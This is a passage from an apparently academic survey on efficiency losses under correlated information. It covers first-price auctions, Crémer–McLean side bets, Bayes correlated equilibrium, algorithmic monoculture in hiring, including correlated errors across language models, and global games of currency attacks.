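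A bidder who bid its full value could never make a profit, so bidders shade their bids. Suppose you have one rival, and your values are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If your value is v and your rival bids half its value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b and earns you 2b(v − b) on average, which is highest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their values, and the outcome is efficient because the bidder with the higher value always wins. The outcome is also efficient with more bidders, as long as their values are independent and have the same distribution.

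If the bidders' value distributions differ, the bidder with the lower value can win. In William Vickrey's 1961 example, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition, so it bids closer to its value. With a value of 0.9, it bids about 0.55 and beats a stronger bidder with a value of 1.4, who bids about 0.54.

Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* that, with independent values, every equilibrium of a first-price auction reaches at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) of the best possible welfare, and that some auctions come arbitrarily close to this bound. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 74.3% and 86.9%. With correlated values, the exact guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

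### Why bidding half your value survives correlation

A guarantee of one half has a very short proof, which Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) give in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*. Take any equilibrium and let p be the highest bid. Imagine that a bidder with value v, acting alone, bids v/2 instead of its equilibrium bid. If it wins, it earns v/2. If it loses, it earns nothing, but then p must be at least v/2. Either way, its payoff is at least

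v/2 − p,

and it is never negative.

Now add up these hypothetical payoffs. The bidder with the highest value, v\*, contributes at least v\*/2 − p, and everyone else contributes at least zero. No bidder gains by deviating, so the equilibrium payoffs must add up to at least as much on average:

E[sum of payoffs] ≥ ½ E[v\*] − E[p].

The seller receives p, so adding E[p] to both sides makes the left side equal to expected total welfare. Expected welfare is therefore at least half of E[v\*], the maximum possible.

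A bidder can do better than bidding half its value by randomising. Suppose it draws its bid b from between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). Winning with a bid of b earns v − b, which cancels the density, so its expected payoff is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. The rest of the proof is the same, and the guarantee rises to 63%.

This argument doesn't require the bidders' values to be independent. Unlike a driver in the routing proof, a bidder can work out its deviation without imagining anyone else's type. It also doesn't need to know whether its value is the highest, because all the bidders consider the same deviation.

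The general theorem covers any auction in which each bidder has some deviation aᵢ\*, possibly random, that depends only on its own value vᵢ and satisfies

Σᵢ E[uᵢ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ; vᵢ)] ≥ λ × (best welfare) − μ × (revenue)

for all values and all bids a, with λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 1. Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium then reaches at least λ/μ of the best possible welfare, whatever the joint distribution of values. In the proof above, λ is ½ and μ is 1.

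Many auctions have no obvious deviation of this kind. In the survey's proof for all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, the bidder with the highest value bids at random and everyone else bids zero. Bidders can follow that plan only if they know who has the highest value, so the proof covers only independent values. The generalised second-price auction, used to sell advertising slots next to search results, is a more favourable case. Roughgarden reports a guarantee of 34.2% for it under any joint distribution, provided that no advertiser bids more than a click is worth to it.

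### How two identical bidders crowd out a third

An example by Syrgkanis shows that the 63% figure cannot be improved. Jin and Lu adapted it in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022). A strong bidder always has a value of 1. Two weak bidders have exactly the same value as each other, and the probability that this value is at most x is

1 / (e(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

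The weak bidders' value is therefore zero with probability 1/e and never above 0.63. Because the weak bidders know that they value the item equally, competition drives each to bid its full value. A strong bidder who bids b wins with probability 1/(e(1 − b)) and then earns 1 − b. Its expected payoff is 1/e for every bid in the range, so bidding zero is as good as any other bid in it.

If the strong bidder bids zero and wins ties, it gets the item only when the weak bidders' value is zero, which happens 37% of the time. Otherwise the item goes to someone who values it less. The weak bidders' value averages 1 − 2/e, so expected welfare is 1/e + (1 − 2/e) = 1 − 1/e, while the best possible is 1. If the two weak bidders had independent values with the same distribution, Jin and Lu's other theorem would guarantee at least 86% of the best possible welfare.

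Choosing a better equilibrium would not remove the loss. Jin and Lu gave the strong bidder a tiny probability of having value zero, and showed that the bad equilibrium is then the only one. But a correlation device with access to everyone's value could remove the loss. It would recommend that the bidder with the highest value bid the second-highest value, and that the others bid slightly less than their own values. The bidder with the highest value would then always win, and nobody could gain more than a trivial amount by deviating.

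### Many items at once

Suppose a seller auctions many items at the same time, each in a separate first-price auction, and each bidder wants only one. The natural deviation is to bid half your value on the item you would get in the best allocation and nothing on the rest, but that item depends on what everyone else wants. If values are independent, a bidder can imagine the others' values, as the drivers imagined trips, and the guarantee is again 63%. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, proved a guarantee of one half for bidders who want several items, provided that two sets of items are never worth more together than they are separately.

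With correlated values, no constant welfare guarantee is possible. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011) showed this for second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*. Their example has n pairs of bidders, and we call the two members of each pair a collector and a dealer. With 10,000 pairs there are 10,100 items. A random 100 of these form a common pool, and each pair gets one of the others as its reserved item. A collector values any pool item or its reserved item at 1, and gains nothing from a second item. The dealer wants only the reserved item and values it at 0.1.

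In the best allocation, every collector gets its reserved item, and welfare is at least 10,000. But a collector sees 101 equally attractive items and can't tell which is reserved. It must outbid the dealer, who bids 0.1, to win the reserved item. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden assume that no bidder's bids on a set of items add up to more than the set is worth to that bidder, so a collector can bid that much on at most ten items. It therefore wins its reserved item at most about 10% of the time. Total welfare is at most about 1,000 from collectors who win their reserved items, 1,000 from dealers and 100 from the pool, which is 21% of the optimum. The loss factor grows as n to the power 1/4.

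The pool plays the same role here as the shared roads in Roughgarden's routing example. It attracts every collector but can serve only a few, and it hides the one item each collector should pursue.

In a first-price auction, a collector might bid just over 0.1 on everything it likes, since it pays only for what it wins. To discourage this, Feldman and colleagues added a risk of winning too many items. Their version has two dealers for each collector, and competition between the dealers pushes their bids up to their full value. With a million of these groups, the pool contains 1,000 items and the dealers' value is again 0.1. But one time in ten, the dealers want nothing and each collector's list consists of items that nobody else wants. The collector can't tell when this has happened. If it bids 0.1 on all 1,001 items in that case, it wins them all and pays about 100 for a set worth 1.

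This danger makes it unprofitable to bid 0.1 or more on over 100 items, so in the usual case a collector wins its reserved item at most 10% of the time. Welfare is at most 28% of the optimum. The loss factor grows slowly, as n to the power 1/6, and reaches 3.6 only with a million groups.

This loss comes from selfishness, unlike the loss on Roughgarden's roads. Public-spirited collectors could bid slightly more than 0.1 on everything in their lists. They would always win their reserved items, and the seller's extra revenue would offset whatever they overpaid. Selfish collectors won't bid this way because they would risk overpaying.

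The auction format also contributes to the inefficiency. If a collector could report that it wanted any one of 101 items, the seller could find the best allocation and charge each winner for the loss it imposed on the others. Honest reports would then be optimal under any prior. But Bhawalkar and Roughgarden note that a bidder with complicated preferences might have to report a value for every possible set of items. With 30 items, there are more than a billion sets.

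### Side bets that take the whole surplus

Bidders usually profit from knowing something the seller does not. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that this profit can vanish if values are correlated, because each bidder's value helps to predict the others'.

Suppose two bidders each value a painting at either 10 or 4, with equal probability. Given one bidder's value, there is an 80% chance that the other's is the same. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which honest bidding is optimal because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A bidder with the low value never makes a profit. A bidder with the high value makes 10 − 4 = 6 if its rival's value is low, which happens 20% of the time, so it expects to make 1.2.

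The seller now adds a side bet as a condition of entry. Each bidder pays 1.6 if its rival bids 10 and receives 0.4 if its rival bids 4.

| Bidder's value | Chance that rival's value is 10 | Expected profit in the auction | Expected cost of the bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 |

Each type expects to lose on the bet exactly what it expects to gain from the auction, so both types are just willing to enter. Honest bidding remains optimal because no bidder can change the outcome of its own bet. The bidder with the highest value still wins, and the seller's expected revenue rises from 6.4 to 7.6, which is the whole surplus.

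If the values were independent, both types would expect the same cost from any such bet, so any bet that lost the high type money on average would drive the low type away. The seller's best option would be to set a minimum bid of 10 and keep the painting when both values are low, which gives an expected revenue of 7.5 out of a possible 8.5.

With more types, the seller needs a condition on beliefs. A bidder's possible beliefs form a matrix with one row for each of its types, containing the probabilities that this type assigns to its rivals' possible types. If the rows are linearly independent, the seller can design a bet with any expected cost it chooses for each type, and honest bidding remains optimal whatever the others do. Crémer and McLean also found a weaker condition, that no row is a weighted average of other rows, which is enough if honesty only has to be optimal when the others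 are honest. Each type then has a bet that breaks even on average for that type and loses money on average for every other, and the seller can raise the stakes until lying is unprofitable.

In the example the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which satisfy both conditions. Under independence all the rows are identical, but even a slight correlation makes them differ. If the chance of matching values were 51%, the seller could still take everything, so the prediction jumps from partial to full extraction as soon as the correlation is positive.

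### Why sellers do not do this

Crémer and McLean themselves thought that their result did not match what happens in real auctions, and economists have proposed several reasons.

One is that the bets can be far larger than the value of the painting. With a 51% chance of matching values, a bidder would have to pay about 75 if the rival's value is high and receive about 72 if it is low, for a painting worth at most 10. Risk-averse bidders would demand compensation for this risk, and bidders with limited liability could refuse to pay. In 1991 Jacques Robert showed that either risk aversion or limited liability removes the jump at independence. Suppose no bidder can lose more than 1. The seller's best bet of this kind still takes 0.75 out of the high type's profit of 1.2 when values match 80% of the time, but only 0.04 out of 2.94 when they match 51% of the time. Side bets are therefore still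 useful to the seller under strong correlation, even if they don't take all of the profit.

Bidders could also collude. If two bidders with high values both bid 4, one of them gets the painting for 4 and both win their side bets. Together they gain 6.8, whereas they would lose 3.2 if they were honest, so colluding makes them 10 better off. Without the side bets, it would make them only 6 better off. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 2000, in a model with two participants, that collusion can prevent full extraction and remove the jump. Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim replied in 2006 that when participants are risk-neutral, a well-designed contract can avoid any loss from collusion in many settings.

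Crémer and McLean's condition means that a bidder's beliefs about its rivals reveal its own value. Zvika Neeman objected in 2004 that two bidders can have the same beliefs but different values. Suppose one bidder type values the painting at 10 and another at 4, and both think there is an 80% chance that the rival's value is high. Every side bet on the rival then has the same expected cost for both types, as it would if the bidders' values were independent, so the type that values the painting at 10 keeps a profit.

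This could easily happen when each bidder's value has a common component c and a private component eᵢ. If all bidders observe c, the seller can discover it by comparing their reports. But each bidder's beliefs about rivals then depend only on c, so bidders can still profit from knowing eᵢ.

How common such cases are depends on how one defines a typical prior. Aviad Heifetz and Neeman argued in 2006 that full extraction is impossible for almost all priors. Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong reached the opposite conclusion in 2013, using a different notion of "almost all". Both results are of little help in judging how often real bidders' beliefs reveal their values, which seems the more important question for an auction designer.

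The seller also has to know the correlation. If values match 70% of the time instead of 80%, the bet costs a bidder with the low value 0.2 on average, so it stays away. If they match 90% of the time, the bet costs a bidder with the high value 1.4, which is more than its expected profit of 0.6 from the auction. The seller can leave some margin for error. Making the bet 0.2 cheaper in both cases would keep the bidder with the low value in the auction at 70%, but would not keep the bidder with the high value in at 90%.

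### Predicting bids without knowing what bidders know

An outside analyst usually knows even less than the seller. Past sales might show how values are distributed, but they rarely show what each bidder had learned about its own value or anyone else's. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed Bayes correlated equilibrium, a solution concept for this situation.

Let θ stand for everything that affects payoffs, such as all the bidders' values, and let ψ(θ) be its probability. Imagine a mediator who sees θ and privately recommends an action to each player, choosing the combination a with probability σ(a | θ). The rule σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player wants to obey:

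Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ, where the sum runs over θ and the other players' actions. If players already know something, such as their own values, the condition must hold separately for each thing they might know. When θ is certain, this reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

The mediator is only a mathematical device. Bergemann and Morris proved that Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if players had some additional private information, possibly correlated in any way. The best and worst Bayes correlated equilibria therefore give bounds that hold whatever additional information the players have. The equilibrium conditions are linear, as they are for ordinary correlated equilibria, so linear programming can find these bounds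 in a game with finitely many actions.

The 63% guarantee for a single item is one such bound. Bidding half your value, or randomising as described above, works equally well whatever else you know, but both require you to know your own value. Suppose that one of ten bidders values an item at 1, the others have no use for it, and none of them knows who is who. They all bid 0.1, which is each bidder's expected value for the item. The item goes to one of them at random, so expected welfare is 10% of what it would be if the bidder who values it won.

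Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, derive bounds on the seller's revenue. They assume that the distribution of values is symmetric across bidders, but the values can be correlated in any way. Their main result is the lowest distribution of winning bids that can arise, whatever information the bidders have and whichever equilibrium they play.

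For example, an oil field might be worth the same amount v to two bidders, with v equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If both know v, they both bid v and the seller gets the whole surplus, which averages 1/2. If neither knows more about v than this, both bid 1/2 and the seller gets the same average.

Now suppose that each bidder receives a private signal and that v equals the higher of the two. The signals are independent, and each is below s with probability √s. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of its signal, so the winning bid is v/3 and the seller gets only 1/6 on average. A bidder who bid more would win additional fields, worth more than its own signal, but paying more for every field it won would exactly cancel the gain. Bergemann and colleagues found that, in general, the information that minimises winning bids leaves bidders indifferent between their equilibrium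 bids and all higher ones.

To see why revenue can't fall below 1/6, imagine that a bidder decides never to bid less than some amount b. This matters only when the winning bid x would have been below b. If the bidder would have lost, it now gains v − b. If it would have won anyway, it now overpays by b − x. Neither bidder can profit from this in equilibrium, so adding their two conditions gives

E[v − b] ≤ E[b − x], averaged over the cases in which x is below b.

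If the seller received too many low bids for valuable fields, this inequality would fail for some b. When the winning bids are v/3, the two sides are equal for every b up to 1/3, the highest winning bid.

The same calculation for independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, gives a minimum revenue of 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096, if bidders might not know their own values. The textbook answer is 1/3 for bidders who know only their own values. In this comparison, correlation raises the seller's minimum share of the surplus from 14% when the two values are independent to 33% when they are identical, because a losing bidder who values the item as much as the winner does has more reason to outbid a low offer.

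According to the working-paper version of *First Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, revenue is highest when bidders know which of them has the highest value, but that bidder has only partial information about the others' values. Bergemann and colleagues also think their results could be used in empirical work. A researcher who observes only winning bids can rule out any distribution of values that could never produce bids that low, without assuming what the bidders knew.

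## Employers screening applicants with the same algorithm

Employers, unlike drivers and bidders, can choose how their types are correlated. If two firms screen applicants with the same algorithm, they get the same information about them, including the same mistakes. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or model. Monoculture can lower the quality of the people hired even if the algorithm is more accurate than any alternative. But under fairly mild conditions, firms that choose their own sources of advice get at least half the value that the best combination of sources would give them, however many firms there are.

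### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that value. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own adviser or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either adviser, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the advisers make independent errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

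Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for an adviser and 2.2 for the algorithm. An adviser then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's first.

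| | B uses its adviser | B uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uses its adviser | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.41 |
| A uses the algorithm | 6.41, 6.14 | 6.19, 6.19 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm's top candidate is worth 7.39 on average, compared with 7.14 for an adviser's. But the second candidate on a shared list is worth 5, the same as one picked at random. If both firms use advisers, the firm that hires second relies on a separate opinion, and its hire is worth 5.27. When both firms switch to the algorithm, they gain 0.25 on the first hire and lose 0.27 on the second.

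Each firm bears only part of that loss, and the rest falls on its rival. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm that keeps its adviser and hires second gets 5.13, because the rival has probably taken the best candidate. By switching to the algorithm, the firm therefore loses only 0.13 when it hires second and gains 0.25 when it hires first.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm with this effect exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models may not. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates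 more likely to be drawn. In that model, an independent second ranking is no better than a shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

The losses in their examples were small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total fell by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. But if some candidates cost more in wages than they produce, the total can be negative in equilibrium and positive at the optimum, and then no ratio can describe the loss.

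### When two firms read the same document

Monoculture can also reduce quality when the shared source is no better than the alternative. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a market in which half the applicants are highly productive. Each of two firms has jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Everyone applies to both firms, and half prefer one while half prefer the other.

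Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or recommendation letters. The score from either document is 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two documents are independent. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a bar, which settles at the level that fills its jobs.

If both firms read CVs, the bar is 0.5. Highly productive applicants clear it 69% of the time and the others 31%. The two groups are the same size and half of all applicants get jobs, so 69% of those hired are highly productive.

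If one firm reads letters instead, each applicant has two chances to clear the bar, so the bar rises to about 1.05. Highly productive applicants then clear it at least once 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, so 73% of those hired are highly productive.

The gap widens with more firms. If ten firms with independent scores filled the same total number of jobs, 81% of those hired would be highly productive, and with 100 firms it would be 88%, while with a shared score it would stay at 69%. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) proves that if large errors are rare enough, as with normal errors, firms with independent scores hire only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. An applicant is hired if their highest score is above the bar, and the largest of many such errors is nearly the same for everyone, so differences in highest scores mostly reflect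 quality. When extreme errors are common, a single one can decide whether an applicant is hired, and Peng and Garg later showed that hiring can then become a lottery as the number of firms grows.

A shared algorithm could do better still by reading both documents and averaging the two scores, which would raise the share of highly productive hires to 76%. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and found the same pattern. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that collecting everything the separate firms would have learned may be too expensive in practice.

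### Why the loss is at most a factor of two

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalises the two-firm model in Jon Kleinberg's earlier paper to any number of firms. Each firm chooses a ranking from a menu that can include both shared and private sources. If different sources err independently and no candidate has negative value, the price of anarchy is at most 2, measured against the best possible assignment of sources to firms.

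The proof fixes the order in which the firms hire and looks at each person a firm would hire under the best assignment. In equilibrium, an earlier firm may already have taken that person before this firm's turn. The optimum therefore splits into two parts:

optimum = value already taken + value still available.

Firms do hire the people already taken in equilibrium, only earlier. The equilibrium total is therefore at least the value already taken.

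Now suppose that a firm whose candidate is still available switches, on its own, to the source it would use under the best assignment. Going down that list, it reaches either the same candidate or someone ranked higher. If the higher-ranked person is at least as good on average, the switch gives the firm at least the value of its original candidate. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the equilibrium total is also at least the value still available. Adding the two inequalities gives

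2 × equilibrium ≥ optimum.

This is a smoothness argument like the one for routing, so the bound also covers correlated equilibria.

The loss can approach a factor of two. Suppose 100 firms face 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another is worth 0.98 and the rest are worth nothing. The firms can choose between two shared rankings. Ranking A always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Ranking B puts the two valuable candidates at random places in its top 100. If all the firms use B, they hire both valuable candidates, for a total of 1.98. If they all use A, the total is about 1, because nobody finds the second valuable candidate. But no firm gains by switching from A to B. With A, a firm has a 1% chance of hiring first and getting the best candidate, while B would give it only about a 1% chance of getting the other one, who is worth slightly less.

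### What happens when rankings mislead

One step in the proof assumed that a higher-ranked candidate is at least as good on average, which can be false. Under the best assignment, the firm passed over the higher-ranked candidate because another firm had already hired them. If that other firm's ranking tended to favor worse candidates, being hired by it would suggest that the candidate is weak.

Kleinberg and colleagues rule this out with a condition called stochastic consistency. Take any two candidates and any two places on the list, and fix everyone else's place. The better candidate must be at least as likely as the worse one to have the higher place. In symbols, if candidate k is worth at least as much as candidate l, and place i is above place j, then

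P(k in i, l in j | everyone else's place) ≥ P(l in i, k in j | everyone else's place).

The standard Mallows model satisfies this. So do rankings based on scores with independent, identically distributed errors from a log-concave distribution, such as the normal, Laplace, uniform or logistic. A ranking that systematically marks down people from one group can violate it.

Without stochastic consistency, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In one example, a shared ranking puts one good candidate first, followed by worthless ones. The firms' private advisers all rank a different group of candidates from worst to best. Each firm prefers the shared ranking, but only the first to hire gets anything from it. If all the firms used their advisers instead, they would hire the whole group, including its best candidate, who is worth far more than the shared ranking's top candidate.

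Milder violations do less damage. If the right order of two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most

1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

This is about 2.2 when δ is 0.1. It is 5 when δ is 0.5, in which case the wrong order may be twice as likely as the right one.

### Why this bound holds when the routing bound does not

Two firms that use the same algorithm have perfectly correlated information, yet the loss is at most a factor of two, whereas the loss from correlated trips had no limit. The losses differ because of what players need to know to play their part in the optimum. A driver's best road depended on trips she could not see, while a firm only has to choose a source, which it can do without knowing what any other firm has learned. The bidders who bid half their values were in the same position as the firms, and their losses were also bounded.

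The hiring result therefore uses a less demanding benchmark. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is worth hiring and that every available ranking is random. A single firm will find that person one time in 1,000, but the price of anarchy is 1 because no choice of rankings would do better. Like Fujii's own-type plans, this benchmark does not count losses caused by missing information.

### Who gets a job and who is rejected everywhere

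Critics of monoculture worry most about applicants whom every employer rejects. Hedden and Raghavan describe the case of Kyle Behm, who received repeated rejections and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

With a fixed number of jobs, monoculture changes who goes without a job but doesn't increase the number of people who do. In the example with CVs and letters, half the applicants get no job either way. When both firms read the same document, 31% of highly productive applicants get no job, compared with 27% when the firms read different ones. With 100 independent firms, the figure would be 12%.

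Applicants who get jobs benefit from monoculture because every firm makes them an offer, so they can all work for their favourite. When the two firms read different documents, only 63% of those hired can work for their favourite. Peng and Garg found that applicants are better off on average under monoculture, measured by how highly they rank the firm they join. But monoculture makes some strong applicants less likely to get a job at all, even though it makes them more likely to get their first choice.

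Independent evaluation also rewards people who apply to more places, since each application is another chance at a high score. With a shared score, extra applications don't help. This matters because some people can afford more applications than others. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

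These conclusions depend on the number of places being fixed. If every bank lends to anyone above a certain score, the number of loans is not fixed, and the cutoff does not fall when banks adopt the same model. Monoculture then does increase the number of people whom every bank rejects.

Separate models can also make the same errors if firms train them on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a rare group of qualified people who may be missing from a training sample. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them. If five firms each collected their own sample of that size, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be only 0.7%. Retraining on the same sample with different random settings can help when errors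 come from randomness in training, but it cannot make up for missing data.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture would keep the same people out of work year after year. They argue that a good algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent job performance, and that a fixed set of separate algorithms could also reject the same people repeatedly. Their argument is reasonable when errors change over time, but less reassuring when an error comes from a gap in the training data, because a new credential may not correct it.

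### How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Firms could try to avoid monoculture by buying models from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the set of 349 models and 60% of the time in the set of 71. If wrong answers were random, the rates would be about 13% and 33%.

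Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ratings. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

In the example with CVs and letters, a correlation of 0.65 between the two firms' errors would remove most of the benefit of using different sources. About 70% of hires would be highly productive, compared with 73% if the errors were independent and 69% if they were identical.

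More recent studies give a mixed picture:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By Kish's formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that strong models agreed on more than 75% of their shared errors when they had to choose between candidates, compared with 50% by chance. When they could decline to choose, agreement fell below chance.
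- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used ten benchmarks and found 48% less correlated failure among the most diverse pairs of models than among the least diverse.

It therefore seems possible to find models with less correlated errors, but buying from different companies is not enough. The form of the question also matters. Kim and colleagues point out that some of the agreement may arise simply because some wrong answers are close to the right one.

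Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with these models. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable for the job.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of several companies, and the worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. The recent models made more correlated errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. As Peng and Garg predicted, applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model.

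Shared preferences can also send everyone after the same option. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents acting as shippers chose among 20 carriers. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier, which attracted up to 76% of requests. Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect. Showing shippers how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled their surplus. Employers may be able to make similar adjustments. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that welfare can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

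### Is a factor of two a small loss?

Hedden and Raghavan describe the possible loss as modest, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Losses are around 5% or less in the more ordinary examples. The example in which the loss approaches half the value of all hires, which would be serious for any labour market, is very contrived. Competition may also limit the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm has missed can hire them.

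This protection depends on firms having independent sources to choose from. If all firms dismiss their recruiters and the remaining AI models make similar mistakes, hiring could get worse while the price of anarchy stays close to 1, because the best available assignment would also be worse.

The ratio also leaves out what firms learn over time. Hedden and Raghavan think this is perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. A hiring platform that always shows recruiters the candidates who currently look best may stop showing someone after an unlucky start and never correct its mistake. Separate platforms would make different early mistakes, so they would be less likely to all overlook the same person. A shared platform could deliberately show some less proven candidates, but recruiters who want the best person today have little reason to use one that does.

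The price of anarchy depends only on the value of the people hired, so it would be the same whether rejections were spread across many applicants or fell on the same people every time. Employers seem likely to lose little by sharing an algorithm as long as it is accurate and they still have alternatives, but a qualified person whom it consistently underrates could be shut out of a career.

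## Depositors and speculators whose information shares an error

Firms that hire from the same pool do best when their rivals want someone else, whereas players in a bank run or a currency attack want to do what the others do. Private errors are useful in such games because they can leave a single equilibrium where common knowledge would leave two. An accurate public forecast can bring the second equilibrium back, and a shared error can set off a run on a sound bank.

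### An attack that works if enough people join

Suppose a government has promised to hold its currency at a fixed exchange rate, known as a peg. Many speculators can each attack the peg by selling the currency. An attack costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the peg breaks. The strength of the peg, θ, is the share of speculators who must attack to break it. If θ is below 0, the peg breaks without an attack, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks.

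If everyone knows that θ is 0.3, there are two equilibria. In one, everyone attacks, because joining the others earns 0.5, and in the other, nobody attacks, because a lone attacker loses 0.5. Both equilibria exist for any known strength between 0 and 1, so the theory does not determine whether a peg in that range will survive. A bank run has the same structure, with depositors withdrawing instead of speculators attacking.

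In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that small private errors can remove this ambiguity, and in 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency attacks. In such a model, called a global game, each speculator observes the strength of the peg with a small private error. Suppose these errors are independent and typically about 0.1, and that the speculators know nothing else about the peg.

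A speculator whose estimate is far below 0 will attack whatever the others do. One whose estimate is slightly higher expects about half of the others to have lower estimates and so to attack. Half is enough to break a weak peg, so it attacks too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to 0.5, where half of the speculators are no longer enough. It also works downward from very strong pegs, which nobody attacks, and stops at the same point. In the only equilibrium, speculators attack when their estimate is below 0.5, so a peg of strength 0.3 breaks and one of strength 0.7 holds.

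For other costs, the cutoff can be found from the beliefs of a speculator whose estimate is at the cutoff. It doesn't know whether its error is high or low compared with other people's, so it thinks every share of attackers between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the strongest peg that breaks has strength θ\*, the chance of success is 1 − θ\*. The speculator is indifferent when this chance equals the cost, so at a cost of 0.2, pegs with strength up to 0.8 break.

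### A forecast that everyone sees

Now add a public forecast z of the peg's strength. Let α be its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and let β be the precision of the private estimates. All errors are normally distributed, and c is the cost of attacking. Suppose speculators attack when their private estimate is below x\*, so that the peg breaks if its strength is below θ\*. In equilibrium, two conditions hold:

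Φ(√β (x\* − θ\*)) = θ\*

Φ(√(α + β) (θ\* − (αz + βx\*)/(α + β))) = c

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. According to the first condition, a peg of strength θ\* attracts just enough attackers to break it. According to the second, a speculator at the cutoff, who weighs the forecast and its own estimate by their precision, expects to break even. Solving the first for x\* and substituting it into the second gives

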